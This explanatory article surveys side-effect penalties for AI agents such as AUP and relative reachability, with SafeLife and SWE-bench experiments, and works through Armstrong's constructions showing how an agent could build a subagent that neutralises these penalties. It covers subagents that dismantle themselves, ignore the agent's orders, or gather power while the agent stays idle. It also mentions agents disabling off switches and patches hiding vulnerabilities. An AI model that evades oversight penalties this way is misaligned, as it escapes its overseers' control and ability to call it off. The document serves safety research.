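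Wainwright and Eckersley first tried penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. On unchanging boards where the agent had to create patterns, a penalty weight of 1 reduced damage to green cells from 0.35 to 0.21 of the maximum, while task performance fell from 0.48 to 0.42.

The same penalty backfired on boards with *spawners*, which produce new yellow cells at random. In the removal task, a penalty weight of 0.5 increased disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new cells, and even the spawners, to keep the board as it had found it. This was the same kind of interference as in the sushi restaurant, but in a much more complicated world. With a weight of 1.5, the agent did almost none of its task.

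Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied AUP to SafeLife. The boards have billions of possible states, far too many to give each one a random reward. They instead had the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the board into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of it each action would allow it to obtain, and 3.9 million more learning its task with the AUP penalty, whose weight gradually rose from 0.001 to 0.1. (One of the four tasks had an extra million steps.)

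On boards with spawners, the agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty and earned 111% of its reward. On the easier of the two pattern-creation tasks without spawners, it caused 28% of the side effects and earned slightly more reward. In the removal task, it reduced side effects by only about a quarter. On unchanging boards with more green cells, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward than the agent with no penalty. An agent with the simple penalty on changed cells protected green cells better in these last two tasks, where nothing moved by itself, but it earned less reward there and usually earned none on boards with spawners.

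Surprisingly, a single, almost meaningless auxiliary reward worked, and Turner and colleagues could not fully explain why. They suspected that destroying a pattern makes many different rewards harder to obtain, so that one reward is often a good sample of the rest. But four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than one, whereas more rewards had helped in the 2019 gridworlds. They also evaluated the agents on the same boards used for training, and side effects tended to increase when they trained on a greater variety of boards. The experiment is good evidence that AUP can work outside tiny gridworlds, but it leaves the reason uncertain.

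### No other agents to build

None of these environments was designed to let the agent make another agent. In the small gridworlds, it could only move, push or touch objects, or do nothing. Some of these gridworlds contained people, but the agent hadn't created or recruited them. Leike and colleagues' 2017 collection, which supplied the box-and-corner environment that several later papers used, left out problems with more than one agent because these were harder to express as gridworlds. Wainwright and Eckersley note that the first version of SafeLife also has no tasks for multiple agents.

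SafeLife comes closest, since its agent can create living cells. Some patterns in the Game of Life, once made, travel across the board by themselves, rather like Armstrong's boulder. On an infinite board, patterns can carry out any computation, so in principle an agent could use cells to build a machine that made its own decisions. But the benchmark boards are only 26 squares wide, and Wainwright and Eckersley describe such structures as fragile and vanishingly unlikely to arise by chance. An agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find one.

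The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about subagents. But Turner and colleagues mention that an agent may have distant effects on the world that its auxiliary values don't reflect. A subagent sent far away would be an extreme case of this problem.

### Overseers' scores instead of rewards

Language-model agents rarely come with a list of states or reward functions from which anyone could calculate attainable utilities. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the attainable utilities with scores from any source:

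D(s,a) = Σ |q_k(s,a) − q_k(s,a₀)|

Each q_k is one overseer's score for an action, and a₀ is a cautious default, such as deferring to a person. An overseer could be a smaller language model that rates how suspicious a piece of code looks. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do, as long as they score harmful actions differently from the default. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it also penalizes actions that score much higher than the default.

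After each action, the method adjusts the penalty's weight:

new μ = old μ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't (values in between are possible), α is the violation rate the designers will tolerate, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises μ by 0.285 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one violation.

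The guarantee follows from a limit on how high μ can go. The method assumes that the default never causes a violation and that every other action incurs some penalty. With finitely many states and actions, there is then a weight μ̄ above which the agent always chooses the default. Once μ passes μ̄, no more violations occur and μ falls again, so it can never exceed μ̄ by more than η. Each violation pushes μ up, and it has only limited room to rise, so violations can't keep happening faster than the target rate. After T actions, starting from a weight μ₀, the average rate of violations is at most

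α + ((μ̄ − μ₀)/η + 1)/T

If μ̄ were 3 and μ₀ were 0, then with η = 0.3 the second term would be 11/T, or about 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose.

The main experiment used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the quickest served as the default. About half the time, the experimenters told the model to hide a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers, each a separate call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, saw every patch alongside four random files from the project and scored it.

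| Method | Vulnerable patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets but improved only modestly on the default. With a target of 5%, the agent solved seven more problems than it would have by always choosing the default, and 15 of the patches it chose contained vulnerabilities. Better overseers would presumably let it solve more problems for each vulnerable patch. The guarantee covers only the rate of violations, so it holds even if the agent gets little done.

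In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventure games with ethical choices, and five overseers scored its options. In one game, with a target of 10%, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. Another test compared the method with ordinary AUP in a gridworld where the danger changed with the seasons. At almost the same violation rate, about 23%, the reward was 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed weight.

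Neither the guarantee nor the two main experiments cover harm done through subagents. The coding agent could only read and search files, write a patch and run tests, and the game-playing agent could only pick from a short list of options, so neither could start another agent. The guarantee counts a violation only if someone detects it and traces it to a particular action. If reports arrive up to d turns late, the bound rises by d/T. Damage by a subagent could therefore count if someone detected it in time and traced it to the action that created the subagent.

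The assumption that the default is always harmless is harder to satisfy. If a subagent is already doing damage, deferring to a person on the next turn doesn't stop it, and raising μ only makes the original agent defer more often.

The overseers could still help before that point. Their scores don't have to describe the agent's own abilities, so an overseer could score an action low because of what it expected a subagent to do. But it would first have to recognise that the action creates a subagent, and in the coding experiment it would have seen only the problem, the patch and four random files.

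## How a subagent defeats a step-by-step comparison with inaction

With the stepwise inaction baseline, D is zero on any turn when A does nothing, however the designers measure the distance between the two worlds. Armstrong's argument in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* starts from this fact. Once SA is running, A can stay idle while SA pursues u as it likes, provided SA leaves A able to go on doing nothing. (In a world with some randomness, the two worlds may differ anyway, but that difference has nothing to do with A.)

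In the lobbying example, SA raised the chance of a council approving a factory from 0.5 to 0.8, so D was 0.3. With the stepwise baseline, D falls to zero. On each turn after SA's creation, the baseline world already contains SA and everything it has told the councillors, so approval is equally likely in both worlds. Armstrong initially asked which impact measures were vulnerable to subagents, and he credits Krakovna, who comments online as Vika, with pointing out that the baseline matters too.

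The penalty can therefore restrain A only while it is building SA. Whether that is enough depends on how cheaply A can build one.

### The teleporter world

Armstrong (2020), in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, gives an example in which A can build a subagent without penalty. A is a robot in a gridworld with a very long corridor. Its goal is to press a blue button, which gives u = 1. Every three squares along the top of the corridor, an alcove contains a teleporter. A robot that reaches a teleporter can teleport anywhere it wants from then on, which makes it very powerful in this world.

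To prevent that, the designers use a single auxiliary reward, worth a large amount Ω if A is ever on a red button. No path leads to the red button, so A can reach it only by teleporting. If A is n moves from a teleporter, it needs n turns to get there and one more to teleport, so it can attain a discounted reward of Ωγⁿ⁺¹.

A starts two moves from a teleporter. With γ = 0.9 and Ω = 100, its attainable utility there is 72.9. If μ is 1, one step closer would raise this to 81, for a penalty of 8.1, and one step further away would lower it to 65.6, for a penalty of 7.3. The blue button is worth only 1, so A never takes either step. But A can still reach the button, because the alcoves are alternately one and two squares deep, and zigzagging through them keeps it exactly two moves from the nearest teleporter the whole way. The penalty seems to have worked, since A does its job and never becomes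 powerful.

Now suppose parts for a second robot are within A's reach. While A assembles SA in a neighbouring square, it stays two moves from a teleporter, and its best route to the red button is still to walk there itself. Its attainable utility stays at 72.9, so D is zero on every turn. When SA is ready, A stops acting permanently. SA walks to the teleporter and teleports to the blue button. Armstrong confirmed in the comments that u counts any robot on the blue button. If u required A itself to be there, SA could carry A.

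The trip takes SA three turns, so building SA is worthwhile if A would need over three turns more to walk to the button than to build SA, as it easily would in a long corridor. If the walk takes 60 turns and building SA takes 10, the reward is worth about 0.25 with SA (0.9¹³) and about 0.002 without it (0.9⁶⁰).

A doesn't even have to stay idle. If D counts only gains in attainable utility, SA can dismantle A, with A's help, and A's abilities will never rise again. If D also counts losses, SA can first commit to teleporting to the red button in two turns if A ever asks, and then dismantle A. A will never ask, but because it could, its attainable utility doesn't change.

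In the comments, Armstrong explained that SA has exactly the same objective as A, including the penalty. But D refers to A's abilities even when SA is the one trying to keep it low. SA therefore doesn't have to limit its own power, only A's, and A is cooperating.

One commenter noted that the example expands A's set of actions, since A can now make requests of SA and program it to follow any policy. Armstrong agreed, though he thought the expansion came from giving A arms that could manipulate the squares around it. The commenter's point helps explain how AUP could have this weakness and still pass its gridworld tests, which gave the agent no way to build another agent.

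### Building a subagent at no cost

The teleporter world has only one auxiliary reward, and A happens to be standing in a convenient place. Armstrong looks for a more general construction in *In theory: does building the subagent have an "impact"?* (2020). He assumes that A can build SA in a single action, which separates the impact of having SA from the impact of building it. The AUP penalty for that action is the sum of the gaps between Q_k(s, build) and Q_k(s, ∅).

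Each Q_k(s, build) describes a hypothetical future, in which A builds SA now and then does everything it can to obtain auxiliary reward k. A can't change the formula. But A writes SA's program, so it can decide how SA would behave in that hypothetical future. Armstrong has A give SA these instructions for its first turn:

- If A has switched to maximising an auxiliary reward, dismantle yourself.
- Otherwise, follow the policy that A has chosen for pursuing u.

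The penalty then disappears in four steps:

1. To calculate Q_k(s, build), suppose that A builds SA and switches to maximising k on the next turn.
2. SA detects the switch and dismantles itself, which returns the world to the state it was in before SA existed.
3. A has used up one turn and is otherwise where it started, just as if it had done nothing. It can therefore obtain exactly as much of k as before, so Q_k(s, build) = Q_k(s, ∅).
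4. SA responds in this way whichever reward A picks, so every term in the sum is zero.

In reality, A doesn't switch to any auxiliary reward. It does nothing, and SA gets on with pursuing u.

Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button, and A is eight moves away. If A does nothing for a turn and then walks to the button, it gets 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If it instead spends that turn building SA and then walks to the button, SA falls apart and A still gets about 0.39.

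Besides the single action, Armstrong assumes that A can make its policy visible to SA and that SA can dismantle itself. He also assumes that if SA were left to run, it would produce no more of any auxiliary reward than A could have obtained by doing nothing for a turn and then pursuing that reward itself.

The construction needs the assumption about what SA produces because, without it, A's best way to pursue k might be to avoid triggering the dismantling. If SA were going to walk over the red button three turns after its creation, A could stay still and let it, which would make Q_k(s, build) equal to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and D about 0.27. So the construction works only for subagents that don't happen to do too well on the auxiliary rewards.

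Armstrong thinks SA very likely has a policy that meets this condition, and sees the challenge as finding one that is also good for u. The condition is probably easier to meet when A is very capable. Q_k(s, ∅) is what A could achieve if it devoted itself to k, including by building a subagent devoted to k. An SA that is making paperclips will seldom exceed that value by accident, but it might well do so if A is weak, and then the penalty would apply.

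Instead of dismantling itself, SA can help or hinder A by the right amount. If SA's help would let A obtain 0.6 of the reward and its obstruction would hold A to 0.2, SA could bring the expected reward to 0.39 by helping slightly less than half the time. Armstrong would be surprised if none of SA's possible policies, from the most helpful to the least, exactly matched the world without SA.

Even when SA can't match every reward exactly, it can adjust them more finely than A's other actions could. Armstrong concludes that building SA would then be the best way to minimise the penalty. Doing nothing would incur a smaller penalty, but A would accomplish nothing. The penalty, which is meant to discourage influence, would therefore give A a reason to create another agent.

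A reader asked whether the problem was that D ignores large changes in Q_k(s, ∅). Armstrong answered that the penalty applies to the difference between acting and doing nothing, not to large changes as such. After SA starts work, A's ability to obtain every auxiliary reward might collapse within a few turns. D is still zero on each of those turns if A does nothing, because A's action is then the same as the inaction it is compared with.

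### How much the construction requires

It isn't obvious how SA could tell what A is trying to maximise. The problem may be circular, because A's best way to pursue k depends on how SA will respond, and SA's response depends on whether A is pursuing k in the best way. Armstrong replied that A wrote SA's program, so it can work out how SA would react. A could also let SA read its mind, but many formal models don't allow this because they treat an agent's mind as separate from the world it acts on.

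A simpler SA may be enough. It could get out of the way whenever A starts to move, without understanding A's goals. Walking towards the red button would then always be A's best way to reach it, so standing still would show that A wasn't trying to reach it.

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, A programs SA to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever A wants, so SA doesn't have to watch A. With a two-turn head start, A could walk to the red button before SA could interfere, so switching SA on doesn't change A's attainable utility.

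Both shortcuts depend on there being one simple auxiliary reward. With thirty, the best way to pursue some of them might begin with waiting a turn, so SA couldn't tell from A's staying still that A was pursuing none of them. A two-turn delay might also be too short, since many rewards take longer to collect and SA could affect them in the meantime. SA has to know more about A's plans as the auxiliary rewards become more varied.

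Armstrong also requires A to design the right policy first and then build the subagent around it. A general-purpose robot with an empty memory would be useful for almost any reward, because A could load a suitable program. A's attainable utility would jump when the robot was nearly finished, and the penalty would apply before A had loaded anything. In the illustrated version, A assembles SA without legs, programs it, and attaches the legs last. Armstrong recommends programming SA as early as possible and making the program hard to change, so that A can never use SA for something else.

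This is easy with three pieces on a grid but much harder in any real setting. A useful subagent might need chips, electricity and a workshop, all of which could serve other purposes until A committed them to SA. Armstrong admits that the practical building is the part of his argument "where there is the most to criticise". He knows it can be done in some situations and, since nobody has proved it impossible in others, expects a superintelligent agent to manage it in most. That is a reason to worry about the penalty, but it doesn't show how A would get the resources.

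Flo, who summarised the teleporter post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, raised a different difficulty. Building a subagent for one auxiliary reward might be much easier than building a general one. If A used its materials on a powerful general subagent, it would lose the chance to build any of the specialised ones, and its attainable utility would fall for every auxiliary reward. Armstrong replied that one subagent is enough, since it can build others, but Flo's point was about what A gives up by building the first. A avoids this loss if SA can quickly turn itself back into the original materials, but not if SA uses up something scarce.

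### Whether rollouts catch the subagent

In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, one participant argued that Armstrong's problem was one of the delayed effects that inaction rollouts are meant to catch. Unsurprisingly, the stepwise baseline misses SA without rollouts.

With rollouts, A's penalty for the turn on which it builds SA is much larger. The designers compare a future in which A builds SA and then does nothing with one in which A only does nothing. Since A actually plans to do nothing after building SA, the first future is the real one, and it includes all of SA's later actions.

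The commenter gave two reasons why A would still escape the penalty in the teleporter world: the auxiliary reward counts only A's presence on the red button, and SA never goes there. If the reward counted any robot and SA did go there, the rollouts would show it. So A can avoid the penalty only with subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards, and designers can choose rewards that any subagent must achieve. The commenter's example was a reward for reaching any state except the one that existed before SA. The rollout leaves that state only if SA exists, in which case it must do so at least once.

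How well this works depends on the length of the rollouts. If the designers compare the futures at a single later turn, as Turner and colleagues do, A could program SA to wait until after that turn to begin. If they average over all later turns, as Krakovna and colleagues do, and discount the penalty at the same rate as u, A gains nothing by making SA wait, because the delay reduces both by the same factor.

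Armstrong's stronger objection was that the penalty for building SA must also exceed the penalties for A's other useful options, because the designers will set μ low enough for A to do something. Suppose a safe plan gives u = 0.8 with a total D of 0.4, and building SA gives u = 1 with a total D of 0.3. A then prefers building SA to the safe plan at every value of μ.

In the commenter's example, the penalty might be very small. Suppose the designers score the reward as relative reachability does, with γⁿ for a state n moves away. Once SA has changed anything, the world is already in a different state, which scores 1. Without SA, A could still reach a different state in one move, which scores γ. With γ = 0.996, the gap is only 0.004, however large SA's changes are.

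The commenter maintained that the penalty would reflect whatever impact SA actually had. They also pointed out that rollouts can make a subagent attractive. On the winding road, A has to turn the wheel at every bend, and each time the rollouts compare its steering with a future in which the car crashes, so A can incur a penalty each time. If A builds SA to drive, it incurs a penalty at most once, when it creates SA, and can then sit still. The commenter regarded this as a general fault in rollouts that researchers still had to fix.

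### Rollouts under a different policy

One apparent remedy for the winding road is to replace inaction in the rollouts with a sensible default, such as following the road. *(In)action rollouts*, which Armstrong posted in February 2020, examines this change when the baseline stays the same. The baseline still replaces A's last action with ∅, but both simulated futures then continue with A following some fixed policy, π₀.

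A can then give SA a program with two parts. While A follows π₀, SA keeps A's ability to obtain the auxiliary rewards at the level it would have without SA. As soon as A does anything else, SA pursues u freely. The penalty for creating SA depends on futures in which A follows π₀, and in those futures SA keeps A's ability at that level. In the real world A does nothing, so SA can pursue u freely as soon as π₀ would have called for anything other than doing nothing. In the car example, A would only have to let go of the wheel to free SA.

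A commenter asked how SA could keep A's attainable utility at the right level for every reward, and for every turn on which A might switch to pursuing it, unless SA did nothing. Armstrong replied that this depends on how soon SA can tell which policy A is following. If SA knows immediately, it has almost no constraints. If it has to wait for A to switch, it must keep control of many rewards in the meantime. A measure that averages attainable utility over the rollout before taking the difference is easier to satisfy, because SA can make up for a loss on one turn with a gain on another. Armstrong thought SA could also defeat a stricter measure that compares the futures turn by turn.

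If π₀ is to do nothing, A can't use idleness as a signal. Armstrong suggested that A could instead take an action with a tiny impact to let SA know that it wasn't following π₀. In the first version of his longer post, A did this by spinning on the spot. This was a mistake, which Armstrong corrected after a reader noticed it. On the turn when A spins, the rollouts compare a future in which A spins and then waits with one in which it only waits. SA runs all over the grid only in the first future, so the penalty for spinning includes everything SA does as a result.

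A more elaborate signal might still work. A could spin on every turn, with SA instructed to start undoing its work whenever A stopped spinning. The two rollouts on any turn would then differ by only one turn of SA's work, even if SA had already transformed the whole grid. But SA's work would have to be reversible, and the small penalties would add up over a long project.

The corrected post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, states that SA is never completely free if the rollouts use inaction or whatever policy A is actually following. Armstrong and the commenter who defended rollouts agree on this. Creating SA in effect replaces the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that begins on the turn of SA's creation. Designers should use the same policy for the baseline and the rollouts, because SA can be completely unrestricted only when the two differ. Neither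 side showed how large the penalty for a real subagent would be under a wide range of auxiliary rewards, or whether it would exceed the penalty for doing the same job safely. One commenter on the teleporter post called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

Rollouts also restore less of the original restriction than designers would want. If the red-button reward counts any robot, A incurs a penalty when SA presses the red button. But SA can still walk into the nearest alcove and learn to teleport, as long as it stays away from the red button afterward. The designers chose the red button only because a robot has to be able to teleport to reach it.

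## What survives when the comparison is with never having acted

The inaction baseline is the world in which A never acted, so nothing A does can change it. If A builds SA and then does nothing forever, the baseline still contains no SA, so D doesn't automatically drop to zero as it does with the stepwise baseline. Results for the inaction baseline also matter for stepwise measures with inaction rollouts, because creating SA in effect turns the stepwise baseline into the inaction baseline. How good those results are depends on whether D measures the world or A's abilities.

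### When the measure doesn't mention A

A non-indexical measure, such as twenty billion questions, describes the world without reference to what A could do in it. Armstrong argues in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that with the inaction baseline, a subagent makes no difference to such a measure, because the measure's description of each of the two worlds doesn't depend on who did what. In the lobbying example, D is 0.3 when SA starts work and is still 0.3 if A has been idle for a year. D is the same whether SA obeys A, ignores A or has dismantled A.

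A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* asks who is responsible when Carl, the son of Alice and Bob, breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age and many other things, and people use a complicated set of rules to settle such cases. A non-indexical measure can be applied without deciding who is responsible. If the vase would predictably be whole had A never acted, the measure penalizes A for the breakage, whether A or SA dropped the vase. The drawback is that it also penalizes A for what people freely choose to do in response to A, as long as A can foresee their choices.

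The same holds for another measure in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, which is based on detectability. If somebody lived in nineteenth-century London and no record of them remains, they probably had very little impact. The designers therefore imagine an ideal judge who receives randomly chosen pieces of information about the world perhaps fifty years after A is switched on. D depends on what share of all the information the judge needs before the evidence is ten times likelier with A on than with A off, or the reverse. The smaller the share, the larger the penalty should be. If SA has covered a continent with factories, a tiny sample is enough, and the judge doesn't have to work out who built them, because they wouldn't exist if A had stayed off.

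But this protection brings back the incentive to offset, which led agents to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Because D also includes SA's effects, A would have reason to reverse SA's changes as well as its own.

### Past the red button

Indexical measures are more complicated, because D depends on what A could do and SA may be able to do far more. Armstrong's example is a grid on which A starts eight moves from a red button. A's goal gives u = 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. There is a short corridor to the blue button, which takes nine turns and runs past the red one, and a winding corridor, which takes 28. The only auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button. (To see why designers might care about this button, Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot lingering near it has a small chance of letting the AI out of its box.)

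If A does nothing, nothing on the grid moves, so the baseline is always the starting position. With γ = 0.9, A's attainable utility for the red button from that position is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. If the designers penalise only gains, D is the amount by which A's attainable utility exceeds 0.43.

| Situation | A's attainable utility | D |
|---|---|---|
| A at its base | 0.43 | 0 |
| A next to the red button | 0.90 | 0.47 |
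| SA next to the red button, A at its base | 0.43 | 0 |
| The same, but SA obeys A's orders | 0.90 | 0.47 |

If μ is high, A has to stay at least eight moves from the red button, so it takes the winding corridor. The blue button is then worth only 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05. SA can take the short corridor, which makes the blue button worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A therefore gains by building SA if building it takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty.

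SA escapes the penalty because D uses A's attainable utility, which is calculated by supposing that A, but not SA, drops its goal and heads for the red button. Even when SA is next to the button and could press it on the next move, A is eight moves away, so its attainable utility remains 0.43. A commenter on the *Appendix* post, which contains the teleporter example, wrote that A imagines changing its own goals but can treat SA as a known quantity. Armstrong agreed that this was part of the explanation.

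Building SA can be A's best choice even when building it incurs a penalty. In the first version of the grid, a one-way door in front of the blue button stops a robot that has come the long way from turning back towards the red button. Without the door, the last part of the winding corridor is within eight moves of the red button, so A incurs a penalty whichever way it walks to the blue button. SA can still go there while A stays at its base, so A will build SA if the penalty for building it is smaller than the penalty for walking.

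### Giving up control

The last row of the table shows what A has to give up. If SA is next to the red button and would obey A's shout of "go south", A's best way to get the button pressed is to shout. That takes one turn, so A's attainable utility rises to 0.9. An obedient SA would have to take the winding corridor, just as A does.

So the penalty does apply to a subagent that A fully controls, because A can do anything that SA can do on A's orders. A can avoid the penalty only by building an SA that won't obey such orders. This is an unfortunate incentive, because if an operator later persuaded A to call off the project, A might be unable to, having made SA disobedient to keep D low.

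### From "can't" to "doesn't"

SA still has some restrictions. Suppose the red button lies in the middle of the short corridor, so that a robot has to step on it to get through. If A programs SA to go that way, A's best way to obtain the auxiliary reward is to wait for SA to press the button. A's attainable utility rises towards 1 as SA approaches the button, so A incurs a penalty. With a high μ, A will send SA by the winding corridor instead. SA may pass close to the red button on the way, since that makes no difference if SA is never going to press it.

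Armstrong then changes the auxiliary reward so that a robot receives it only by staying on the red button for an odd number of turns. SA can now walk straight down the short corridor, pause on the button for one extra turn, and move on without triggering the reward. A can't use the same trick, because its attainable utility is what it could get if it tried to collect the reward, and an agent trying to collect the reward wouldn't stay the extra turn. A therefore incurs a penalty merely for approaching the button.

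The designers wanted A to be unable to bring about certain results, but SA only has to refrain from bringing them about. Armstrong describes this as a change from AUP, which limits an agent's ability to change certain quantities, to the "twenty billion questions" approach, which limits how much those quantities actually change.

A commenter on the teleporter example disagreed with a comparison of this kind, suggesting auxiliary rewards based on the pixels in a camera image and arguing that these don't resemble twenty billion questions. That seems right, but it makes the result worse for AUP. Designers choose the facts in twenty billion questions so that nobody can gain much power without disturbing some of them, but they don't choose AUP's random rewards for that purpose. If the rewards depend on what A's own camera sees, SA may be able to take over everything else as long as it leaves that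 view unchanged.

### Excess power

Armstrong's proof covers any number of auxiliary rewards and any environment. It assumes that A has programmed SA to follow policy σ(π) if A follows policy π. Let v_k(π, π′) be how much of auxiliary reward k the two will obtain from the current state if A follows π and SA follows π′. Let B_k be A's attainable utility for k in the baseline, which A can no longer affect.

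A's *excess power* is how far its attainable utility is above the baseline:

P_k(A) = max over π of v_k(π, σ(π)) − B_k

The excess power of the pair is what they could achieve if both of them were trying to obtain k:

P_k(A, SA) = max over π and π′ of v_k(π, π′) − B_k

When SA is next to the red button and ignores A, the excess power is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 for A alone and 0.90 − 0.43 = 0.47 for A and SA together.

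The pair's excess power is always at least as large as A's. If policy π gives A its maximum, the pair can do at least as well by having A follow π and SA follow σ(π), and it may do better with some other combination.

The penalty has the form D = Σ w_k f(P_k), as in Krakovna and colleagues' general formula. The designers can calculate it from A's excess power, which gives D(A). They would prefer to limit D(A, SA), the same penalty calculated from the pair's excess power, but they would have to define a subagent to specify it. So it matters whether limiting D(A) also limits D(A, SA).

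**Penalties on losses.** Here f(x) is −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so f never rises as excess power rises. Since the pair has at least as much excess power as A, it follows that

D(A, SA) ≤ D(A)

and any limit on A's penalty also limits the pair's. For example, suppose A's attainable utility was 0.43 in the baseline and has fallen to 0.30, but the pair could obtain 0.60 together. A has lost 0.13 and the pair has lost nothing.

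When the penalty counts only gains in power, f(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise, so f never falls as excess power rises. The inequality is now reversed, D(A, SA) ≥ D(A), so a small penalty for A places no upper limit on the combined penalty for A and SA.

A weaker limit does follow. Let π* be the policy that A will really follow. Its result can't be better than the best A could do, so

v_k(π*, σ(π*)) − B_k ≤ P_k(A)

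The left side is the amount of reward k the two will actually obtain, minus the baseline. Keeping A's excess power low therefore keeps this difference low, which is the "doesn't" restriction in mathematical form.

The weaker limit is also looser than the comparison with twenty billion questions suggests. If A does nothing, nobody ever presses the red button, so twenty billion questions would compare SA's behaviour with a probability of zero. The weaker limit instead uses B_k, which is the 0.43 that A could have obtained by devoting itself to pressing the button. If A were very capable, B_k would be close to the maximum for most rewards, so A and SA could bring about a great deal without exceeding it.

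### A subagent that needs its maker's legs

To show that the penalty on losses holds, Armstrong moves the red button 15 moves away from A's starting position. A's attainable utility in the baseline is then 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, and A is now penalized whenever its attainable utility falls below that. SA comes without legs, so A has to give its own legs to SA.

Without legs, A can't walk to the red button. If SA is independent, there are two possibilities:

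- SA doesn't press the red button within 15 turns. A can't press it either, so its attainable utility falls below 0.21 and it incurs a penalty.
- SA does press the red button within 15 turns. A incurs no penalty up to that point, but the button pays only once. A's attainable utility then drops to zero and stays there, while the baseline remains at 0.21.

In the second case, A incurs a penalty of 0.21 on every later turn. If A discounts penalties at the same rate as rewards and μ is 1, the penalties add up to about 2.1, discounted to the turn they begin. The blue button is worth at most 1 to a robot that is about to press it.

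An obedient SA avoids the problem. A can give away its legs and still order SA to the red button, so its attainable utility needn't fall as long as SA stays close enough. A then orders SA to the blue button instead. The penalty still serves its purpose of preserving A's ability to get the red button pressed, although A now exercises that ability through SA.

This example supports another doubt that Flo raised in the comments on the teleporter post. Flo didn't see why SA should be only mildly restricted, since building an agent that would permanently weaken A ought to incur a large penalty. Under a penalty on losses, building such an agent does incur a large penalty, unless SA leaves A another way to obtain the auxiliary rewards, such as asking for them.

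### Penalising every change

AUP penalizes the absolute value of each change, which is the penalty on gains plus the penalty on losses, so two limits remain when A has a subagent. A and the subagent together must stay able to obtain at least about as much of each auxiliary reward as A could in the baseline, and they must not actually obtain much more than that.

These demands conflict, because a subagent that disobeys A helps with the penalty on gains, while one that obeys A helps with the penalty on losses. Armstrong's solution is an SA that obeys A to a limited extent. Suppose A could originally reach the red button in eight turns, and SA now has the only pair of legs. SA must stay within eight moves of the button, ready to go there on A's orders, but always take exactly eight turns to press it. A's attainable utility then stays at 0.43. Armstrong compares this to spending your cash so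 that you have little in your pocket, while carrying a bank card so that you could always get more.

On this grid, the arrangement restricts SA by keeping it near the red button, but it restricts a more powerful SA less. A robot that can teleport can always reach the button within one move, so it can go anywhere and still keep its promise to press the button eight turns after A asks. *Appendix* says that, in general, a powerful SA has many ways to hold A's expected rewards at a chosen level, and that the construction there also works with the inaction baseline. It adds that this baseline is less tidy, especially in a world that changes by itself, which may make a suitable SA easier or harder to build.

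### A inside the box

In the extreme version of this arrangement, which Armstrong calls the ultimate "sub"agent, A is sealed in a box inside SA and never says anything. SA has promised to obey A's orders, but only in circumstances that will never arise.

To see how this removes the penalty, suppose that A has only two kinds of action left. It can do nothing, or it can ask SA to increase one of the auxiliary rewards. SA then needs to meet two conditions:

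1. While A is silent, SA never brings about more of any auxiliary reward than A could have obtained in the baseline.
2. If A asks for an auxiliary reward, SA can provide at least as much of it as A could have obtained in the baseline.

Whenever SA can provide more than the baseline amount, it promises to limit its help so that A gets exactly the baseline amount by asking. A's attainable utility then equals the baseline for every auxiliary reward, so D is zero. A doesn't ask for help, and SA pursues u.

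SA's power doesn't appear in either condition except as a help, since a more powerful SA can more easily keep the promise in the second. Armstrong's conclusion is that SA is simply A with fewer restrictions. The original penalty applies to a silent program in a box, and SA has to respect only the weaker one, which doesn't stop it from gathering power. (He also notes that A could sometimes manage something similar by restricting its own future actions, with no subagent at all.)

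### Three measures compared

Armstrong summarises the results for the inaction baseline by asking whether A can build a subagent and whether that subagent would neutralise the penalty.

| Measure | Can A build SA? | Does SA neutralise the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| AUP | Probably | Mostly |

With the stepwise baseline and no rollouts, the last column would be "yes" in every row.

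Relative reachability allows A to build SA because it penalises A only for making states harder to reach, and a new helper usually makes them easier to reach. The designers have to leave A and its subagents out of the description of a state, because otherwise building SA could itself put some states out of reach. AUP probably also allows A to build SA, but A has to design SA so that it doesn't make A more powerful, as a new helper usually would.

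The difference between relative reachability and AUP comes from f, the function that decides whether losses or gains count, and not from the choice to measure states or rewards. A version of AUP that penalised only losses would be as safe from subagents as relative reachability is.

But designers can't simply drop the penalty on gains, because in Turner and colleagues' tests an agent without it disabled its off switch. A subagent defeats the part of AUP that was supposed to limit A's power. Relative reachability keeps its guarantee largely because it was never meant to limit power. Armstrong similarly writes that his results undermine the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability.

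Naiff and Goel's 2023 review reports the same results for losses and gains, including the caveat that A must not control SA once SA starts acting. They call the remaining restrictions on SA loose. They also see subagents as one symptom of a wider problem, since A could instead persuade a person to do what it wants.

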